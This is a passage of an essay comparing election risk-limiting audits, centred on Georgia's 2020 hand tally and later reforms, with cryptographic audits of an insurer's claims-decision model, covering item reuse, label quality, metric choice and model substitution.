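Showing the drawn claims only to the insurer under audit would give each insurer its own 40 audits, provided that the insurers did not share what they saw. Retiring claims does not by itself skew later audits, because the retired claims were drawn at random using the seed, so the remaining ones are also a random selection from the original list. This would not hold if the body retired only the claims that the model got wrong.

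The body could instead leave published claims in the pool. Each audit then draws any given claim with probability 2.5%, and after t audits the share of the pool that the public has seen is, on average,

1 − 0.975ᵗ.

Suppose the insurer's next model has memorised the right decisions for all published claims and is 90% accurate on the others. The table shows how it would score on average in a fresh draw from the whole pool.

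| Audits so far | Share of the pool published | Average score of the 90% accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 22% | 92.2% |
| 20 | 40% | 94.0% |
| 28 | 51% | 95.1% |
| 40 | 64% | 96.4% |

After 28 audits, a model that is wrong on one in ten new claims would look 95% accurate, even though the draw was fair and the proofs were valid.

Adding 250 new claims after each audit keeps the pool full. Insurers receive claims every day, so this needs little beyond the expert's time. Replacing items is harder for a benchmark that has to pay specialists to write questions. Scores from different years also stop being comparable if the new items differ from the old ones.

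With trusted hardware, the insurer learns its score without seeing any claims, so the same pool can serve many audits. But hiding every claim would also hide mistakes in the expert's decisions, so the body would have to show some claims to someone. It needs to do this only once for each version of the list, because the commitments keep the claims fixed from one model's audit to the next. If 3% of the claims had wrong decisions, a random 100 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. Opening 100 claims, 1% of the pool, would therefore give reasonable assurance about the decisions. If the claims contain medical details, the body may have to open them to an independent auditor instead of the public.

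Hiding the claims does not prevent repeated draws, so the insurer would still have to register one version of its model before the draw and accept the result.

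## What a passed audit proves, and the dispute over Georgia

A passed election audit is evidence that a full hand count of the paper ballots would show the reported winner, but it can't show that the ballots match what voters chose. Similarly, a passed model audit is evidence that the committed model does well on the committed list, but it can't show that the list resembles the model's real work. Georgia counted every presidential ballot by hand in November 2020, but the dispute over its voting machines continued.

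### Georgia's hand tally of 2020

In September 2020, Georgia's State Election Board began to require a statewide risk-limiting audit after each November election in an even-numbered year, with a risk limit of 10%. According to the Carter Center's *The Georgia Risk-Limiting Audit/Hand Tally* (2021), the secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, had to choose whether to audit the presidential race or one of two US Senate races. VotingWorks had estimated from polls that auditing the special Senate election would take a sample of only about 1,900 ballots. For the presidential race, which Joe Biden led by 0.3% over Donald Trump, its estimate was about 1.5 million. That figure seems to be based on a high chance of finishing in one round. Under the BRAVO formula, an audit at this margin takes about 510,000 draws on average, but a 90% chance of finishing in one round requires about 1.6 million.

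On 11 November, after the counties had prepared their manifests, Raffensperger chose to audit the presidential race and ordered a hand count of every ballot. With nine days left before certification, counting every ballot was easier than finding 1.5 million particular ones. Georgia had also done little to explain sampling to the parties or the public, and the Carter Center thought even a careful sample would probably have met with suspicion.

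The counties had less than 48 hours to prepare. From 13 to 18 November, pairs of workers sorted the ballots by candidate and counted the piles, while 52 Carter Center monitors watched in 25 of the 159 counties. Late in the count, officials found votes missing from the reported totals. About 2,600 ballots in Floyd County had been left out because a scanner had jammed and its memory card was corrupted. The Carter Center also mentions about 3,000 votes on memory cards that staff had not uploaded properly. It first attributes these to four counties including Floyd, then refers to "all three counties", so the 3,000 probably came from Fayette, Walton and Douglas.

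A sampling audit would probably have missed them. A sample of 1,900 ballots would have contained about two of the 5,600. Workers would have read those two without noticing a problem, because Georgia's ballots carry no identifier that would let them look up each one's machine record.

The hand count confirmed Biden's win, and the state certified the result on 20 November. The published figures are broadly consistent, but some are less precise than they appear.

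| Published figure | What the numbers give |
|---|---|
| Biden's margin was 0.3% (VotingWorks' *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020)) | By hand, 2,475,141 votes to 2,462,857, a lead of 12,284, or 0.25% |
| A sample of 1.5 million was 25% of the votes (Carter Center) | About 30% of the 5,025,683 votes it reports elsewhere |
| The total changed by 0.1053% (VotingWorks) | About 5,300 votes |
| The margin changed by 0.0099% (VotingWorks) | About 500 votes |
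| Most counties found no change (Georgia Secretary of State) | VotingWorks has 103 of 159 counties changing by less than 0.05%, which is not the same as no change |

The margin changed little because larger differences cancelled out. Other errors, or the newly found ballots, must have offset most of the roughly 3,000 extra votes that Fulton County's data entry mistakes gave Biden.

The Carter Center calls a full hand tally a risk-limiting audit with a risk limit of zero. This is true if workers read every ballot correctly, but VotingWorks cites research in which hand and machine counts normally differ by 1.0% to 1.5%, several times Biden's margin. Errors that fall evenly on both candidates don't change the lead, so the result is still credible. The best evidence for it, though, is that people and scanners read the same ballots in different ways and found nearly the same lead.

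### Ballots printed by a machine

Since 2020, Georgia's in-person voters have made their choices on a touchscreen, and a ballot-marking device has printed a sheet with a text summary and a QR code. The scanner counts votes from the QR code, which voters cannot read.

In the hand tally, workers read the text, while the scanners had read the codes, and the two leads differed by only about 500 votes. If the codes and the text had differed enough to change the winner, the tally would almost certainly have shown it.

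Philip Stark objects that the printed text itself may be wrong. A hacked or faulty device could print a vote for B, in both text and code, when the voter had chosen A. A hand count would then match the machine count and give the same wrong winner. The risk limit protects only against outcomes that a full hand count *of the paper* would overturn, so the audit would stop at the usual point, however strict the limit. Stark therefore holds that no audit of such ballots can limit the risk of a wrong winner.

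The objection matters less if voters check their ballots and catch mistakes. The Carter Center cites a University of Michigan study in which 40% of voters checked their printed ballots and only 6% caught errors the researchers had introduced. In surveys during Georgia's November election, 90% of voters said they had reviewed their ballots.

Switching 6,142 votes is enough to create Georgia's margin of 12,284. If 6% of the affected voters noticed and got a corrected ballot, a cheat would have to switch about 6,530 votes, and about 390 people would notice, or between two and three per county. If 90% of voters looked at their ballots, and those who looked caught the error at the same rate as in Michigan, about 960 people would notice, or six per county. Some of them would assume they had pressed the wrong button, and a poll worker can't tell a bad device from a voter's mistake.

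This calculation shows what an audit could miss, but there is no sign that such tampering has occurred. After the 2022 audit, state officials said there was no evidence of tampering with voting equipment during an election, Mark Niesse of the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. They added that paper ballots provide a record for checking computer tallies. Those ballots can be used to check the scanners, but if a device misprints a ballot, the paper record itself is false.

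Officials also argue that the alternative is worse. In July 2026, the Georgia Secretary of State's *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026) announced a check of 1,111,856 ballot images from the June runoff. Raffensperger said that a mismatch between what voters intend and what the ballot shows is likeliest when people mark ballots by hand. After the November 2026 election, a similar check of 4.2 million ballots found 204 images with discrepancies, only 14 of them from ballots printed by the devices, according to CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026). (The reported accuracy of 99.999% does not match these numbers, since 204 ballots in 4.2 million leave 99.995%. The state may have counted votes instead of ballots.)

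Messy marks are a real drawback of hand-marked ballots. But the comparison cannot settle the dispute, because a misprinted ballot is legible and would not appear among the discrepancies.

The Carter Center concluded that the close match between the counts should help allay concerns about both the marking devices and the scanners. Its evidence supports the claim about scanners much better than the claim about marking devices. An audit of printed ballots can expose a faulty scanner, and Georgia's audit found several thousand uncounted votes. It seems reasonable to run such audits and describe them as checks of the counting, but calling them proof that voters got the winner they chose goes too far.

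### Are the labels right?

In a model audit, the auditor checks the model against a label, which is the expert's decision on each claim. Suppose the insurer's model drafts a decision on every claim, and the expert reviews and signs it. If the model is wrong on 10% of claims and the expert, like the voters in Michigan, catches only 6% of the errors, the labels disagree with the model on 0.6% of claims. An audit of a fairly drawn sample would then estimate the model's accuracy at about 99.4% instead of 90%.

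Cryptography can show that nobody changed the labels after the draw, but not that the labels were correct to begin with. To establish that, the expert has to judge the claims without seeing the model's draft, and a second expert should independently judge some of the same claims.

Reviewers can also miss defects in the items they open. Karamuk and colleagues point out that their detection figures assume that a reviewer recognises a bad item when it comes up. If reviewers recognise only half of the defects they see, the 65% chance of catching at least one of ten bad items at a 10% sampling rate falls to

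1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

### QR codes and the courts

The main lawsuit over Georgia's voting machines, *Curling v. Raffensperger*, began in 2017, when the state still used paperless machines. After Georgia bought the marking devices, the plaintiffs amended their complaint to challenge those too. The district court granted partial relief. In *Donna Curling, et al. v. Brad Raffensperger, et al* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit threw out the lower court's order about paper backups of the voter check-in list and dismissed the appeal over the scanners. Judge Amy Totenberg later dismissed the case. According to The National Pulse, a partisan news site, she recognised substantial concerns about the system's security but held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not suffered the kind of injury that allows someone to sue. A dismissal for lack of standing does not decide whether the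 devices record votes faithfully.

Lawmakers have done more to change the system than the courts have. In 2024 they banned QR codes for the official count from 1 July 2026, but they did not find a replacement in time. One Republican legislator warned that without a new law, counties might have to count all votes by hand in the midterms (AP, *Georgia’s QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms*, 2026). Lawmakers passed Senate Bill 3EX in a special session on 23 June, and Governor Brian Kemp signed it two days later (Ballotpedia, 2026). Capitol Beat reports that the law postpones the ban until 1 January 2028 and removes Raffensperger from planning the next system. CBS News gives January 2027 for the ban, but it may have confused this with the deadline for a committee's recommendations. The committee must focus on hand-marked paper ballots, according to *Ballot QR code bill headed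 to governor* (Homan, 2026). If Georgia adopts them, Stark's objection will no longer apply to most of its voters.

The audits have led to a new lawsuit. On 13 November 2026, members of the Coalition for Good Governance, an advocacy group that was also a plaintiff in *Curling*, sued in Fulton County. Counties send cast-vote records to VotingWorks for the audit, and the group says a known software flaw lets people recover the order in which a scanner read the ballots. Someone who also knows the order in which people voted could then identify their votes. According to the group, a Princeton researcher recovered the order of about 1.5 million ballots from the May primary, and tests in two counties linked most voters to their ballots. This is the plaintiffs' account, written the day after they filed. The suit seeks to stop VotingWorks from accepting such files, not the audits themselves.

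### Compliance audits and evidence-based elections

Hand counting cannot show that the ballots in the box are the ones that voters cast. A separate compliance audit checks this. Officials compare the number of ballots with the pollbook, account for spoiled and unused ballots, and inspect the seals and each box's custody records.

The Carter Center's notes show why someone has to check how ballots are stored and sealed. Monitors saw boxes with so many layers of tape that they could not tell who had opened them or when, and one box had a hole large enough for a hand. In one county, an open box sat under a table during lunch. State rules require a log of seal numbers before and after the audit, according to Verified Voting's *Georgia Audit Laws*, but only one monitor mentioned a numbered seal.

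Workers also had no instructions for using the manifests. When one count came up 20 ballots short three times, officials searched the scanner and found the ballots stuck inside. When a count in another county was also 20 short, an official had the workers sign the manifest and continue. The Carter Center judged that ballot security held up overall, and there is no sign that anybody tampered with a box. But a compliance audit would have required an explanation for the second shortfall.

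Stark and the computer scientist David Wagner combined the two kinds of check in an idea they called evidence-based elections. They argued that officials should give the public convincing evidence that the reported winner actually won. That takes a paper record that voters could check, a compliance audit to establish that the record is still complete and intact, and a risk-limiting audit to check the reported outcome against it. If the compliance audit fails, the risk-limiting audit cannot confirm the result, because its sample comes from a record that has not been shown to be trustworthy. The reported winner may still be right, but the public lacks convincing evidence of it.

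Stark's objection to printed ballots is hard to answer with better procedures because seals and logs protect a sheet only after the device prints it. A misprinted ballot can therefore pass every compliance check.

Some Republican observers in Georgia were unknowingly asking for a compliance audit. One complained that counting the marks "doesn't tell us whether those are legitimate votes". That is correct, because a risk-limiting audit does not check signatures or eligibility, but it was no reason to doubt the count they were watching.

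### Does the pool resemble real use?

For a model, the compliance audit has to ask where the committed items came from. Besides checking that the list is complete, the auditor needs to know whether it looks like the model's real work. Suppose that 80% of the insurer's archive is car claims and 20% is home claims, and that the model is right on 98% of the car claims and 86% of the home claims. Its accuracy on the archive is

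0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 86% = 95.6%.

If the insurer then sells mostly home insurance and half of its new claims are home claims, accuracy falls to 92%, though every proof about the archive remains valid.

Cryptography can help with this check once somebody has set a standard for which differences matter. For example, a regulator could require the insurer to commit to its live claims each month, and a proof could then show that the archive had the same mix. But an auditor who checks only the mix of car and home claims will miss a change in the customers' language or age.

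### Who chooses the contest

Georgia's rule in 2020 let one elected official, Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger, choose which contest to audit after the results were in. He chose the presidential race, which was the hardest to audit. Had he picked the special Senate race, a sample of about 1,900 ballots would probably have been enough, and the audit would have produced no evidence about the presidential result.

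Colorado's Secretary of State also chooses which contests to audit. In 2025 the department chose them three days after the election, when most votes had been counted. An official who wanted an easy audit could choose lopsided contests, and the audit would still meet its risk limit, because the limit covers only the audited contests.

A contest with a wide margin takes few ballots to audit. In November 2026 Texas began its first statewide audit under laws passed in 2021, using the US Senate race, in which James Talarico led Ken Paxton by nearly 1.2 million votes out of about 10 million, according to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026). With a 12% margin and a 5% risk limit, BRAVO needs about 420 ballots on average. Auditing that race is worthwhile, but it provides no evidence about closer contests on the same ballot.

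Georgia has since taken most of the choice of which contests to audit away from its officials. Raffensperger audited two contests in the May 2026 primary. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026) noted that this was the first time the state had checked more than one. Under Senate Bill 3EX, counties must now audit the contest at the top of the ballot and every contest for president, either house of Congress, governor, lieutenant governor, secretary of state and attorney general. According to Verified Voting, five politicians, including the minority leaders of both state chambers, also choose one more contest by majority vote from a list of lesser offices. If they cannot agree in time, the chair of the State Election Board decides. The law also caps the risk limit at 6% in 2026 and 5% from 2028.

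That November, state employees rolled 20 dice to start a record 20 audits, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026). Workers hand counted more than a million ballots, and 99.98% of the votes matched the reported results, as the local site Focal News reported in *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026).

### Who chose the metric and the threshold?

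A model owner who picks the statement to be audited has the same freedom as an official who picks the contest. Suppose an expert would refuse 50 of every 1,000 insurance claims. A model that approves every claim is 95% accurate but never catches a bad one. The insurer could choose "at least 94% accuracy" as the statement to be audited before the seed is published, and pass honestly.

Registering the metric and the threshold before the draw does not stop the insurer from choosing a flattering metric, because it has known its model for months and does not need the seed to pick one. Someone else therefore has to choose the metric. Georgia's law suggests an approach. A rule would name the measures that every audit must cover, such as the share of bad claims the model catches and its accuracy for each main group of customers, and a panel that includes the insurer's critics could add one more.

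### When a failed audit changes nothing

A risk limit is only useful if a full hand count can replace a wrong result. Let α be the risk limit and b the chance that officials adopt the hand count's winner when it differs from the reported one. A wrong outcome is then corrected with a probability of at least

(1 − α) × b.

With a 5% risk limit, a wrong reported outcome has at least a 95% chance of being corrected if officials always comply with the hand count. That minimum falls to 47.5% if they comply half the time, and to zero if the law gives the hand count no effect and they ignore it.

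Georgia law requires audits to finish before certification, but Verified Voting finds nothing in it about whether their results are binding. In 2020 the hand tally did not replace the reported totals, which mattered little because both counts had the same winner. The recount that did have legal standing, which Trump requested, scanned the ballots again from 24 November to 3 December. It therefore relied on the QR codes, while the hand tally of the printed text had no clear legal force. Senate Bill 3EX changes this for a few close races by requiring a hand recount if the margin is within half a percentage point. AP lists eight statewide offices, but only the top two contests on the ballot qualify, and Homan names only the races for governor and lieutenant governor.

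Some checks cannot expand into a full count. Suppose officials read 1,000 ballots, publish the result and stop, whatever they find. If the reported winner actually lost by two points, the sample would still show that candidate ahead about a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, officials would see contrary evidence but have no duty to act on it. Such a check may be useful, but it is not risk-limiting. For a similar reason, Hall and colleagues did not call Boulder's 2008 audit risk-limiting.

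An audit's consequences depend on more than its legal force. Cris Feldman, a Texas lawyer who has defended Democratic candidates against election challenges, told Houston Public Media that he did not expect the audit to change the Senate result and was more concerned about whether officeholders would respect it.

The same formula applies to models, with b as the chance that a failed audit keeps the model out of use. Cryptography can make a failure hard to hide, for example through NoCherry's rule that a missing item counts as a bad one, but a contract or a regulator has to keep the failed model out of use. If an insurer is allowed to keep using a failed model, b is zero, and even the strictest statistical test does not protect its customers.

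### Is the audited model the one in use?

An owner can also pass the audit with one model and serve customers with another. The insurer might commit to a large, accurate model, then handle some claims with a cheaper one. Requiring proof that a live answer came from the committed model would expose the switch, but proving every answer takes a lot of computation, so the check has to be limited to a random sample.

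Suppose the insurer decides 10,000 claims a month and uses the cheaper model for 500 of them. At the end of the month it publishes a commitment to every claim and answer, and a public seed then picks 60 claims for which the insurer must give proofs. The chance that all 60 came from the audited model is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, assuming the cheaper model's answers differ from the committed model's. The commitment has to come before the seed, as in the audit.

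The insurer could also leave the 500 claims off the monthly list. Customers can detect this if each one receives a signed answer and can look it up on the list. If one customer in 100 checked, the chance that nobody noticed 500 missing answers would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. But this works only if customers know that they can check and someone listens when they complain.

These proofs still leave gaps around the model. If the model produces a score and the insurer refuses claims above a cutoff, committing only to the weights would let the insurer change the cutoff after the audit. The commitment should therefore cover the whole program, including the cutoff and any instructions given to a language model. Even then, the proof covers only the claim as entered. If a clerk types 12,000 dollars instead of 1,200, the correct model will process the wrong amount, much as a working scanner will count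 the wrong vote if a faulty marking device printed it.

Staff may also overrule the model. To find out whether its answers reach customers, an auditor can draw claims at random and compare the letters customers received with the committed answers. Cryptography can fix which claims the auditor must check, but a person has to obtain and read the letters.
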